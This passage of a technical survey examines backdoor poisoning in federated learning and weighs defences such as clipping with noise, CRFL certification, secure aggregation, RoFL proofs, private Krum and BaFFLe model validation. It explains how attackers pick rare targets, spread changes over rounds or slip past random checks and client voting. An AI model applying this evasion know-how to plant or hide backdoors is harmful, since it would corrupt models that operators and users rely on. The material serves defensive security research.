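Sun and colleagues and Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues reached different conclusions, and the main difference between their experiments is the data that honest clients held. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest clients held correctly labelled examples of what the attacker wanted to change, whereas in *Attack of the Tails* they usually held none. The attacker's share does not explain the disagreement. Both experiments used EMNIST with 3,383 clients and 30 per round, and *Attack of the Tails* had one attacker in every ten rounds, a share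 of 0.33%, which is the lower of the two shares that Sun and colleagues tested. Sampling does not explain it either, because Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues found that attackers whom the server selected at random also succeeded, only more slowly when there were fewer of them.

The formula η · c · p/u shows how the two assumptions interact. The table gives the highest average shift attackers can sustain when c = 3 and η = 1.

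| Share of the shift that honest clients undo per round | 3.3% attackers | 0.33% attackers | 0.01% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 0.3 |

Suppose a backdoor needs a shift of 1. Attackers with 0.33% of the clients fail if honest clients undo 5% of the accumulated shift per round, but can succeed in just over 100 rounds if honest clients undo only 0.1%. Attackers with 0.01% of the clients fail in all three rows of the table. They would succeed only if honest clients undid almost nothing, and would then need more than 3,000 rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical for training on phones, so that many rounds is possible. Real training is less regular than this, and nobody knows u for a backdoor that has not been found, so the table shows only how strongly the result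 depends on each assumption.

The attacker has more control over u than over p, because phones are expensive but an attacker can freely choose a trigger that honest clients are unlikely to have, or a phrase with no correct completion. This is a reason to doubt that the EMNIST result of Sun and colleagues carries over to an attacker who picks the easiest target. However, the model seldom makes a decision on an input that almost nobody holds, unless the attacker can supply that input when the model is in use.

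Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under conditions they consider practical. Between 1 and 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server selected ten clients at random each round. Clients had moderately unequal data, devices of different speeds and unreliable connections. The attackers were not supposed to scale up their updates. The researchers report the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the final 10% of rounds, rather than in the last round alone, so that a brief peak does not count as a success.

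Several attacks worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. On hospital records from Texas, the edge-case attack remained effective at every attacker share, while three other attacks did much worse. On shopping records, an attack that splits the trigger between clients reached a high ASR at one attacker share, but main-task accuracy collapsed there too, so an operator would have noticed. Increasing the number of attackers did not always make an attack more effective.

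These results suggest that many published ASRs are too high for real deployments, but they do not settle whether clipping is enough, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues used FedAvg without any defence. They also changed the data, devices and connections at once, so it is unclear which of these changes weakened the attacks. Their preprint leaves out the triggers and other attack settings, which makes the results hard to check.

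They also understate how often attackers take part. They calculate that when the server selects a tenth of the clients, an attack over five consecutive rounds has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. That is the probability for one particular client. If an attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the server selects at least one of them in about 67% of rounds, and the probability that it does so in five consecutive rounds is about 13%. A gradual attack does not need consecutive rounds.

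Estimates of a practical attacker share therefore still differ widely. The 2026 paper's range of 1% to 10% is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for manipulated updates. At shares of around 0.3% to 1%, the experiments in *Attack of the Tails* are good evidence that clipping with weak noise does not reliably stop a backdoor on rare inputs. At 0.01%, clipping may well be enough, but none of these four papers tested it against a rare-input backdoor at that share over thousands of rounds.

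Many operators may not have chosen any defence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning and found robust aggregation rules in only three. Twelve support differential privacy, which in federated learning usually begins with clipping, so most operators can probably adopt clipping more easily than Krum. Clipping can work even when the server sees only the sum of the updates, if clients prove under encryption that their updates are within the norm cap.

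### What stronger noise costs

To defend against rare-input backdoors, an operator could lower the norm cap and add more noise. In word prediction with 1,000 clients per round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack survived clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 50 clients. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

Later tests on text found a similar trade-off. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a Reddit model had attack success rates of about 62%, 60% and 70% when update norms were capped at 10. Weak noise lowered the first two rates to 57% and 55%. Local differential privacy, in which clients add noise themselves, lowered all three to 45%, 43% and 55%. In another test in the paper, local differential privacy reduced main-task accuracy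 significantly more than clipping or weak noise did.

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack on text models that changes only the weights representing rare words. With the strictest norm cap and the most noise that did not harm ordinary performance, the backdoor ended up nearly as strong as it was without a defence. Doubling the noise noticeably reduced performance on the main task, but the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time.

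Noise does not reduce accuracy evenly. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly, and gradually increased the noise. The noise suppressed the backdoor, but accuracy fell more on the Southwest planes than on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes or the test set as a whole. A likely reason is that many clients repair the damage to common classes in every round, while damage to a rare group is repaired only when one of its few members takes part. Noise removes a backdoor much as it removes what the model has learned from a small honest group. Unlike a detector, clipping with weak noise never excludes such a group outright, but this advantage shrinks as the operator adds noise.

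### Certified robustness

With enough noise, it becomes possible to prove that certain attacks cannot change a prediction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, developed a method that does this for backdoors:

1. The server averages the updates as usual.
2. It shortens the whole global model, not the individual updates, to a maximum length.
3. It adds noise to every weight and sends the model to the clients for the next round.
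4. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model. For each input, the copies vote on the class.

The server then calculates a radius for that input. If the attackers changed their training data by less than the radius, the vote would have had the same winner without the attack. The proof works because clipping and noise keep the model trained on poisoned data close to the one clean data would have produced.

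The winner needs a clear lead because the copies are only a random sample. With N copies and an error probability a, Xie and colleagues subtract √(ln(1/a)/(2N)) from the winner's share of the vote and add the same amount to the runner-up's. For 1,000 copies and a = 0.001, this adjustment is about 5.9 percentage points. A vote of 54% to 46% becomes 48.1% to 51.9%, so the method gives no answer. A vote of 80% to 20% passes because the winner still leads by 74.1% to 25.9% after the adjustment.

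The guarantee excludes the attacks that are hardest for clipping to stop. The proof assumes that each attacker attacks only once and that all of them do so in the same round, so it does not cover a backdoor that builds up gradually. The guarantee also holds only if the attackers' changes to their examples and labels stay within the radius. A small mark in the corner of an image may fall within it, but replacing an ordinary picture with a photograph of a Southwest plane is a much larger change. A valid certificate means only that the attack did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

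More noise increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy, as *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) also notes. When Shejwalkar and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy, while plain averaging and clipping alone both reached 86.6%. Another certified defence reached 74.2%. It trains hundreds of separate models, and its guarantee assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients rather than on how much they change their data.

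## Secure aggregation: defending when the server cannot see single updates

Krum, FLAME and norm clipping require the server to read each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent by revealing only the sum of all updates. An operator who uses it must either give up most of the defences described so far or accept the overhead of running them on updates the server cannot read.

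### What a single update reveals

As in the Reddit experiment, training a keyboard model changes the weights for a word only if the client has used that word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that anyone who reads a user's update can list the words that user recently typed by checking which of these weights changed. The server doesn't need this information, because it can improve the model with the sum of all users' updates, which reveals only that at least one user typed a given word.

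An update can also reveal the pictures a client trained on. Suppose a client trains for one step on one picture. For a unit in the network's first layer, the gradient of the weight attached to pixel j is e · xⱼ, where xⱼ is the pixel's brightness and e is the unit's error signal. The gradient of the unit's bias, a constant that the unit adds to its input, is e. If the server receives gradients of 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights of two pixels and 0.50 for the bias, it can divide the first two by the third to get the pixels' exact brightness values, 0.2 and 0.9.

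If the client trains on several pictures at once, the division yields a mixture of them, and taking several local steps blurs the result further, so a FedAvg update is harder to invert than a single gradient. But *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed sensitive training data from the gradients clients sent.

### Three clients and their masks

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which clients add random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 10. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each pair agrees on a random number: A and B on 62, A and C on 15, B and C on 81. In each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the shared number to its own, and the other subtracts it.

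- A sends 3 + 62 + 15 = 80.
- B sends 5 − 62 + 81 = 24.
- C sends 10 − 15 − 81 = −86, which is 14 modulo 100.

The server adds 80, 24 and 14 and gets 118, or 18 modulo 100, which is the sum of the clients' numbers, 3, 5 and 10. It cannot work out the three numbers, because many other sets of numbers could have produced the same messages. For example, if the clients had held 18, 0 and 0 and the masks had been 47, 15 and 71, they would also have sent 80, 24 and 14. Bonawitz and colleagues state as a lemma that the masked values are uniformly random apart from their sum. In a real round, clients mask every weight of their updates this way.

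The sum itself still reveals some information. If A and B pool their numbers, they can subtract 3 and 5 from 18 and learn that C holds 10. The protocol therefore hides a client's number only among those of other honest clients, so a sum over 1,000 phones hides much more than a sum over three hospitals.

Phones often lose their connection during a round. If C drops out before sending its message, the server has 80 + 24 = 104, or 4 modulo 100, instead of the correct 8. The leftover masks are 15 and 81. To remove them, the server needs C's secret key, so C splits that key into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the other clients. Any large enough group of those clients can then help the server reconstruct the key.

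This recovery can expose the value of a client that was only slow. If C's message of 14 arrives late, the server can add 15 and 81 to it and learn that C holds 10. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask, which it splits into shares in the same way. For each client, the server may ask for shares of either the key or the private mask, and honest clients never reveal both.

Masking adds fairly little communication and computation. Clients derive long masks from short shared keys, so they don't have to exchange the masks. For 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client sends 1.73 times as much data as without masks. In their prototype, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 values, a client needed 1.7 seconds of computing time and the server 4.9 seconds. When 30% of clients dropped out, the server's time rose to 414 seconds, because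 it had to recompute the masks that each of the 300 missing clients shared with each of the 700 others.

In this protocol, every client shares a mask with every other client. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduced the overhead per client so that it grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of clients.

### What the server can no longer compute

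The defences need information that a sum does not contain. The table shows three sets of numbers that all add up to 18.

| Clients hold | Sum | Median | Distances between pairs | Sum after capping each value at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 10 | 18 | 5 | 2, 5, 7 | 14 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 18 |
| 0, 0, 18 | 18 | 0 | 0, 18, 18 | 6 |

A server that knows only the sum, 18, cannot tell which row applies, so it cannot compute the median, the distances Krum needs or the effect of clipping. It also cannot compute the angles between updates that FLAME needs, or the angle between each update and the server's reference that FLTrust needs. The server can use the sum to calculate how well the updates agree with the reference in total, but not to give each client a separate weight. It also has no record of each client's past updates, which FLDetector needs.

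Some defences still work because they act after the updates are summed. The server can add noise to the sum, and it can clip the norm of the global model's parameters, as CRFL does. It could also count the signs for each weight if clients also submitted a masked vector of +1s and −1s, but an attacker could submit 1,000 instead and the server could not see which client sent it.

The masking protocol does not check what clients submit. As *SAFELearning* (2021) notes, an attacker can send any parameters because encryption hides the local model. Bonawitz and colleagues, who acknowledged the problem, expected to notice an obviously malformed sum and repeat the round with other clients, but not to catch a client that merely doubled its values.

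A model replacement attack can make the sum of the updates much longer than usual. If ten honest updates have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another, their sum has a length of about 3.2. If one of the ten clients instead sends an update of length 10, the sum has a length of about 10.4. The server can notice this and discard the round, but it cannot identify the client, which may return in a later round. An attacker who spreads the change over many rounds leaves the length of the sum almost unchanged. The server can still test the aggregated model for suspicious behaviour, as BaFFLe does.

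### Proving that an update is within the cap

Bonawitz and colleagues considered asking clients to prove that their inputs were within a permitted range. In 2017, by their estimate, even one such proof with the best technique they knew would have cost more than the entire protocol. RoFL, the system of Lycklama and colleagues, makes such proofs affordable for small models:

1. For each weight, the client sends a commitment, which fixes the value without revealing it. The server can combine the clients' commitments into a commitment to their sum.
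2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the committed values is true and reveals nothing else about them. The statement is either that every weight lies within a range or that the length of the whole update is below the cap.
3. The server checks the proof and rejects the update if it fails.
4. The server removes the masks from the total and applies the sum to the global model.

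To prove that an update's length is below the cap, the client also commits to the square of each weight and proves that the squares add up to less than the square of the cap. The client must also prove that each weight is small, because the arithmetic wraps around and a large weight could otherwise add nothing to the sum. Modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0.

RoFL needs only one server. It keeps updates private even if the server is malicious and colludes with some of the clients, but its guarantee that the sum is correct holds only if the server follows the protocol. That is a reasonable assumption, since the operator wants a correct model.

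However, the proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. For an update of about 262,000 weights, a client with 16 processor cores needed 157 seconds to prove the length, and a weaker machine needed 514 seconds. The client sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without encryption, and the server needed about 20 seconds to process each client's submission.

Lycklama and colleagues reduce the time these proofs take in two ways. For the length proof, clients train the model within a smaller random subspace, so they send fewer numbers. On CIFAR-10 with 273,000 weights, this cut the time per round from 2,250 to 208 seconds, but accuracy was 82%, compared with 86% without proofs. For the range proof, the server checks only a random selection of weights, which it chooses after the client has committed to all of them. This took 131 seconds per round, and accuracy was 85%.

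The random check assumes that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of the weights out of range. Each check then misses with a probability of at most 0.995, so about 3,700 checks reduce the risk of overlooking the attacker to one in 100 million, however large the model is. But a backdoor may need far fewer weights. In an experiment by Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 1,000 of a network's 11.7 million weights, or 0.009%, carried nearly the whole attack. If only those were out of range, 3,700 checks would find one of them about 27% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues accept that such an attack is possible but consider it very difficult. Random checking also does not work for the length proof, because an attacker could exploit the wraparound with a single unchecked weight.

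### What a proven cap does against backdoors

A proof lets the server enforce a norm cap but does not make the cap more effective. Lycklama and colleagues tested caps on the digit and image tasks that earlier researchers had used, with one attacker among the 30 or 40 clients in a round. Without a cap, a single scaled update planted the backdoor. Caps of 4 for digits and 5 for images prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to the cap.

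When the attacker took part in every round, whether caps stopped the backdoor depended on the target. For inputs that Lycklama and colleagues regarded as common, such as 7s that the attacker wanted the model to read as 1s, caps of 1 for digits and 5 for images stopped the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy. Caps had limited effect for rare inputs, such as the Southwest planes of *Attack of the Tails*. This supports the explanation that the earlier studies disagreed about clipping mainly because they chose different targets. However, the boundary between common and rare is loose, because Lycklama and colleagues count green cars as common although CIFAR-10 contains very few of them.

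Sun and colleagues had found a cap of 3 sufficient for digits, with the same number of clients and an attacker in every round. The tighter cap of 1 in the RoFL tests may reflect a stronger attack, which simulates the next few rounds of training and chooses an update whose effect will last through them. An operator who picks a cap therefore has to guess how capable the attacker is. RoFL can set the cap automatically, from an update the server computes on public data or from the median length of the clients' updates.

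### Computing Krum on secret shares

Krum needs the distances between updates, which clients can compute through secret sharing without revealing the updates. The masking protocol uses secret sharing only for keys.

Suppose A again holds 3 and B holds 5. A picks a random slope of 4 and hides its number in the line 3 + 4x. It sends each client one value of the line, 7 at x = 1, 11 at x = 2 and 15 at x = 3. B picks a slope of 1 and sends 6, 7 and 8 in the same way. A single value reveals nothing about the hidden number, because for any number there is a slope that produces that value.

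Each client subtracts the two values it holds and squares the result, which gives 1, 16 and 49. The server can use these three results to reconstruct the curve they lie on, 4 − 12x + 9x². Its value at x = 0 is 4, the squared distance between 3 and 5. In actual protocols, clients use modular arithmetic and add further random terms, because the rest of the curve would otherwise reveal something about the inputs.

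BREA (2020) and ByzSecAgg (2023) use this approach to run Multi-Krum. Their server learns the distance between every pair of updates and the sum of the selected updates, which can narrow down what the individual updates are. For example, if three clients hold the numbers 3, 5 and 10, a server that knows the distances (2, 5 and 7) and the total (18) can conclude that they hold either 3, 5 and 10 or 9, 7 and 2. In a model with millions of weights, the same information leaves far more possibilities, because the whole set of updates could be rotated in many ways without changing the distances or the sum. The server can still tell which clients have unusual data.

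Another problem with plain Krum is that it outputs a single client's update, so even if it runs under secure computation, the server receives what secure aggregation was supposed to hide.

### Private Krum when clients hold different data

BREA and ByzSecAgg inherit Multi-Krum's assumption that honest clients hold similar data. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) adds nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with a combination of its nearest neighbours before Krum or Multi-Krum runs. Mixing is hard to do privately. If clients knew who their neighbours were, they would learn something about each other's data, and if the server saw sums over small groups, it might be able to work out individual updates.

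In this protocol, the server reconstructs the distances and picks each client's neighbours. It then requests the sum, or mixture, of those neighbours' updates using private information retrieval, which hides from the clients which updates it is requesting. The clients add a common random mask that the server does not know, so the server receives only a masked sum. It splits this sum into shares and returns them to the clients, who remove the mask from their shares and compute the distances between the mixtures. Krum's output is then a mixture of many updates, so using it no longer exposes a single client.

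Egger and Bitar tested this with 40 clients, ten of them malicious, on MNIST digits with a Dirichlet α of 0.1. The table shows the highest accuracy during training, averaged over five runs. The Multi-Krum column represents BREA and ByzSecAgg.

| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden bias | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Inner product manipulation | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
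| Reversed signs | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| False labels | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Egger and Bitar say that the earlier countermeasures fail when client data differ. Their results support this for two of the four attacks, under which Multi-Krum without mixing classified only about half the digits correctly. Against the other two, it did almost as well without mixing as with it. Mixing raised Multi-Krum's accuracy by 0.8 to 14.5 percentage points, but it still misclassified about 40% of the digits under the two harder attacks. The theoretical guarantee is also loose. For ten attackers among 40 clients, their bound on the squared error is at least 2.7 times the variance of the honest updates, while the theoretical minimum for any rule is 0.5 times that variance.

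All four attacks aim to lower general accuracy, so the experiment does not measure whether mixing helps against a backdoor. The protocol also assumes that no client colludes with the server, because a single client could give the server the common mask. With 40 clients and ten attackers, the protocol tolerates at most nine clients pooling what they receive to spy on others.

The main drawback of mixing is the extra communication. With m clients and d weights, each client in BREA exchanges on the order of md numbers, because it sends a share of its whole update to every other client. With mixing, this rises to the order of m²d. For 40 clients, that is about 40 times as much, ignoring constant factors. Egger and Bitar do not report running times.

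### Other people to trust

Secure multi-party computation can in principle calculate any function of secret inputs, so it could run Krum, the median or a clustering algorithm. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected these general methods for phones because some work well only for two or three parties, and others require each client to send a share of its whole update to many others.

One way around this is to split the work between two servers. A client that holds 10 could send 73 to one server and 37 to the other, which add up to 10 modulo 100. Each server receives a random number, but together they can calculate with the hidden values. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues designed a private version of FLAME for two servers. The Prio system uses several servers to check efficiently that each client's input is valid, which the masking protocol cannot do.

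The privacy of each update then depends on the servers not comparing their numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues note that applications with several servers already existed in 2017. But people in the federated learning industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set them up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. Competing banks might find this easier than a phone company would, because each bank has a reason not to collude with the others.

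Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Schemes that support only addition can compute a sum but not a median or a distance. Bonawitz and colleagues also found them inefficient or dependent on a trusted party that hands out keys. Lycklama and colleagues compared the commitments in their own system, RoFL, with a lattice-based encryption scheme. For 8,192 weights, a range proof took 5.5 seconds with RoFL. With lattice encryption, it took 208 seconds with one proof system and 16,896 seconds, or almost five hours, with another. The faster lattice option had a proof of only 0.2 KB, but it needed a setup phase that someone has to carry out honestly.

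Trusted hardware moves the trust to the processor's manufacturer. Part of the chip runs a program in memory that the machine's operator cannot read, and the chip gives clients signed evidence of which program it is running. Clients could encrypt their updates for that program, which could decrypt them and run any defence at ordinary speed. But a flaw in the chip could expose every update at once. In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues proposed such hardware for a much smaller task, the key exchange at the start of the protocol, when a dishonest server could otherwise impersonate clients.

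### Adding up small groups

The server could also combine secure aggregation with bucketing by running the protocol within each random group and applying a robust rule to the group averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests this combination. It needs no new cryptography and takes less work, because only clients in the same group have to agree on masks. With 1,000 clients in 100 groups of ten, that means 4,500 pairs instead of 499,500.

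Larger groups hide individual clients better but are more likely to contain an attacker. If 5% of clients are malicious, the chance that a group of ten contains no attacker is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A median can still tolerate the 40% of group averages that are contaminated. With groups of 50, only 8% of the averages would be clean, so no rule could rely on an honest majority. If 1% of clients are malicious, 90% of the groups of ten and 61% of the groups of 50 are clean.

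Bucketing also makes attackers harder to spot, especially in larger groups. In a group of ten, the average contains a tenth of an attacker's deviation, while the random variation between honest clients shrinks only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. An update that would stand out by six standard deviations on its own therefore stands out by only 1.9 in a group average.

Zhu and colleagues assume that clients draw their data from one distribution and that the server does not collude with any of them. If one update in a group of ten is malicious, the server cannot identify which client made the average suspicious, so it has to discard the nine honest updates too.

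### Costs for ten clients and for a thousand

The table lists measured resource use. The RoFL times include training, and Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the 2,250-second figure from shorter runs. "Masking" in the last column means secure aggregation without proofs.

| Method | Clients | Weights | Time | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, Bonawitz and colleagues | 1,000 | 100,000 | 28 s per round | 1.15 MB |
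| Masking, in the RoFL tests | 48 | 273,000 | 21 s per round | baseline |
| RoFL, length proof | 48 | 273,000 | 2,250 s per round | 36 × masking |
| RoFL, length proof, compressed | 48 | 273,000 | 208 s per round | 5 × masking |
| RoFL, range proof, random checks | 48 | 273,000 | 131 s per round | 24 × masking |
| RoFL, range proof, random checks, text model | 48 | 818,000 | 1,114 s per round (masking: 881 s) | 25 × masking |
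| Lattice encryption, faster proof system | 1 | 8,192 | 208 s per proof | 0.66 MB |

Proofs can add little time when training itself is slow. They increased the time by 26% for the text model, compared with a factor of six for the image model. The increase in traffic was about the same for both.

These models are small, and the computation grows with the number of clients at a rate that depends on the defense. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Deshmukh, 2024) lists the computation for FLTrust as proportional to md, where m is the number of clients and d is the number of weights. For Multi-Krum, it is proportional to m²d, because Multi-Krum compares all pairs of updates. For a model with ten million weights, m²d is a billion operations with ten clients and ten trillion with 1,000. If a server can read the updates and performs 100 billion operations per second, it needs a hundredth of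 a second for a round with ten clients and 100 seconds for one with 1,000.

When updates are secret-shared, every client has to repeat this calculation on the shares it holds. At a billion operations per second, a phone would need one second in a round of ten clients and almost three hours in a round of 1,000. The next table gives approximate traffic for the same model, assuming four bytes per number. It leaves out constant factors for the two Krum protocols, so their true figures are probably higher. The RoFL figure is scaled up from the 75 MB measured for 262,000 weights.

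| Traffic per client and round | 10 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 40 MB | 40 MB |
| Masked update | under 80 MB | under 80 MB |
| RoFL, length proof | 2.9 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Multi-Krum on secret shares | 400 MB | 40 GB |
| Multi-Krum on secret shares, with mixing | 4 GB | 40 TB |

RoFL's traffic per client does not depend on the number of clients, but each client would need about 100 minutes to produce its proof, and the server would need about 12 minutes to check it. Checking the proofs of 1,000 clients would take more than eight days on one machine, although the operator can divide the work among many. Ten hospitals with good connections could use any option in the table. For phones, only masking is practical at this model size, unless they send far fewer numbers.

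Egger and Bitar propose a way to do that. All clients draw the same random direction in the space of weights, move the model slightly forwards and backwards along it, and report how much their loss changes, so each direction requires one number instead of a full update. They fine-tuned a language model with 355 million weights using 15 clients, three of them malicious, and five directions per round. The private protocol with mixing handles on the order of 15² · 5 = 1,125 numbers per client and round. Over the 20,000 rounds of training, this adds up to about 23 million numbers per client, less than a tenth of one ordinary update. The malicious clients in this test again tried only to lower the model's accuracy.

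## BaFFLe: letting clients test the global model, and what it costs

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but not the new global model, which the server has to send out for the next round. BaFFLe, a defence by Andreina and colleagues, checks that model for backdoors. The server asks a random group of clients to test each new global model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. The server doesn't need to read individual clients' updates, so it can keep using secure aggregation.

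Since only the attacker knows the trigger, the clients check whether the model's mistakes on ordinary inputs have changed unusually. Andreina and colleagues expect a new backdoor to have side effects. For example, a model that has just learned to classify some cars as birds will probably misclassify a few other cars. An attacker can remove these side effects on its own images but cannot check for them on images it has never seen. Differences between clients' data, which cause trouble for defences that compare updates, should therefore make this defence harder to evade.

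### How a client reaches its vote

Each new global model goes through four steps:

1. The server draws n clients at random and sends them the new model together with the last ℓ + 1 models that passed the vote.
2. Each client runs all these models on its own labelled data and works out how the errors changed from each model to the next.
3. The client votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones.
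4. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and starts the next round from the previous one.

For each class, the clients measure the share of their examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that belong to other classes but get this label. With ten classes, the change from one model to the next consists of 20 numbers.

Suppose a client holds 500 images, 50 of them cars. The old model misclassified four of the cars. The new one misclassifies 14 and labels the additional ten as birds. Misclassified cars have risen from 0.8% to 2.8% of the client's images, and images wrongly labelled as birds have risen by the same two percentage points. If no error rate changed by more than half a percentage point in earlier rounds, this change stands out.

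The client uses the Local Outlier Factor (LOF) to decide how far is too far. LOF divides a point's average distance to its k nearest neighbours by those neighbours' average distance to their own k nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the point lies in about as dense a spot as its neighbours, and a higher value means it is more isolated.

For a simple case with a single number, suppose the count of misclassified cars changed by 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four earlier rounds and by 10 in the latest. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of 10 are 3 and 2, at an average distance of 7.5. The average for each of these neighbours is 1.5, so the LOF is 7.5/1.5 = 5. A change of 4 would have scored only 1.3. (LOF counts the distance to a neighbour as no shorter than that neighbour's own distance to its k-th nearest point, which keeps tight clusters from producing extreme ratios.)

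With ℓ = 20, a client uses k = 10 and votes to reject if the newest change's LOF is above the average for the last five accepted changes. The operator does not have to set a threshold for each task, but an ordinary change can easily score above the average of five others, so a single client will raise many false alarms.

### Results on a stable model

Andreina and colleagues simulated 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST, with a Dirichlet α of 0.9. In each round, ten clients trained and ten validated. One attacker used model replacement, which installs the whole backdoor with a single scaled-up update. The attacker wanted the CIFAR-10 model to label cars in front of a striped background as birds, and the FEMNIST model to read one entire class of characters as another.

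The test began with a model that had trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was more than 90% accurate. It trained for 20 more rounds to build a history, and the attacker then attempted to insert the backdoor in rounds 30, 35 and 40. Andreina and colleagues repeated this five times for each of three ways of dividing the data between the server and the clients. The table shows the range over these three splits when only clients vote and q = 5.

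| History length ℓ | CIFAR-10, clean models rejected | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | FEMNIST, clean models rejected | FEMNIST, attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a history length of ℓ = 20, the clients caught every attack and rejected few clean models. A history of 10 was too short for FEMNIST, and one of 30 was too long for CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues could settle on 20 because they could count the missed attacks, but an operator can count only rejections. With ℓ = 10 on FEMNIST, an operator would have seen no alarms and could not have known that the defence missed every attack.

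The perfect detection rate is also based on few attacks. With three attacks per run and five runs for each of three splits, there were at most 45 attacks per dataset. A defence that misses 5% of attacks would still have a 10% chance of catching all 45.

The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because no validator held a picture with the trigger. On FEMNIST, the attack changed the label of a whole class, so any client with a few characters of that class could detect the change. Every validator did, and the result was the same whether the server required three votes or nine. On CIFAR-10, values of q from 5 to 7 kept both kinds of error low.

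Voting matters because a single validator rejects too many clean models. On CIFAR-10, a server that judged alone at ℓ = 20 also caught every attack, but it rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. The rate was 13.6% in the split where the server held about as many images as one client. If ten clients each made mistakes at that rate, independently, five or more would reject a clean model in about 0.6% of rounds. The measured rate was 2.9%, so either the clients' mistakes partly coincide or clients with uneven data make more mistakes.

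### Adaptive attacks and young models

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows ℓ and q and adjusts the poisoned model until it would pass validation on the attacker's own data. They write that BaFFLe detects between 95% and 100% of such attacks, but their results for individual data splits vary more than that. Client voting alone missed 11.1% of the attacks in one split and none in the other two, an average of 3.7%. The server alone missed a third of them in two of the three splits. With clients and server both voting, BaFFLe detected every attack.

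All these percentages are multiples of one ninth, so each split probably had nine attacks, and 11.1% would be one missed attack. Client voting also missed 11.1% of the non-adaptive attacks in a different split. The samples are too small to show whether adapting helped the attacker.

This attacker could practise on only one client's data, and an attacker with 20 clients would have a better idea of what data the validators hold. Andreina and colleagues argue that more malicious clients would make an attack stealthier only against detectors that examine individual updates, which is true if the attackers still install the backdoor in one round. But if they spread the change over many rounds, each new model differs little from the last, and once the clients accept it, they judge the next model against a history that includes it. None of the BaFFLe experiments covers such a gradual attack.

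BaFFLe also needs a fairly stable model. Early in training, honest updates change the errors sharply from round to round, so clients would reject many clean models and slow training down. Andreina and colleagues therefore tested switching BaFFLe on late. The attacker planted backdoors in rounds 100 and 300, before the defence was running, and then attacked about every 15 rounds from round 530 to 680. The early backdoors faded within a round on CIFAR-10 and lasted somewhat longer on FEMNIST. Of the later attacks, BaFFLe missed one on FEMNIST and none on CIFAR-10.

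Starting the defence late therefore seems safe against backdoors that fade quickly. But a backdoor that honest training hardly weakens could survive until the defence starts, and clients would then treat its effects as normal because they look only for changes.

The validation step needs labelled examples from a manageable number of classes. Clients that train an image classifier already have these. But in word prediction every word is a class, so a model with a 50,000-word vocabulary would have 100,000 error rates, and most of those words would never occur in a given client's text. Andreina and colleagues tuned their validation method to semantic backdoors in image classifiers and suggest that other methods could replace it for other kinds of backdoor.

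### How many wrong votes BaFFLe can absorb

Malicious validators can vote to keep a poisoned model or to reject a clean one. Honest validators also make mistakes. Let n be the number of validators, n_M the number of malicious ones, and ρ the share of honest validators who judge wrongly. (Andreina and colleagues switch between this meaning of ρ and its opposite.)

For the clients to reject a poisoned model, the honest validators who judge correctly must reach the quorum:

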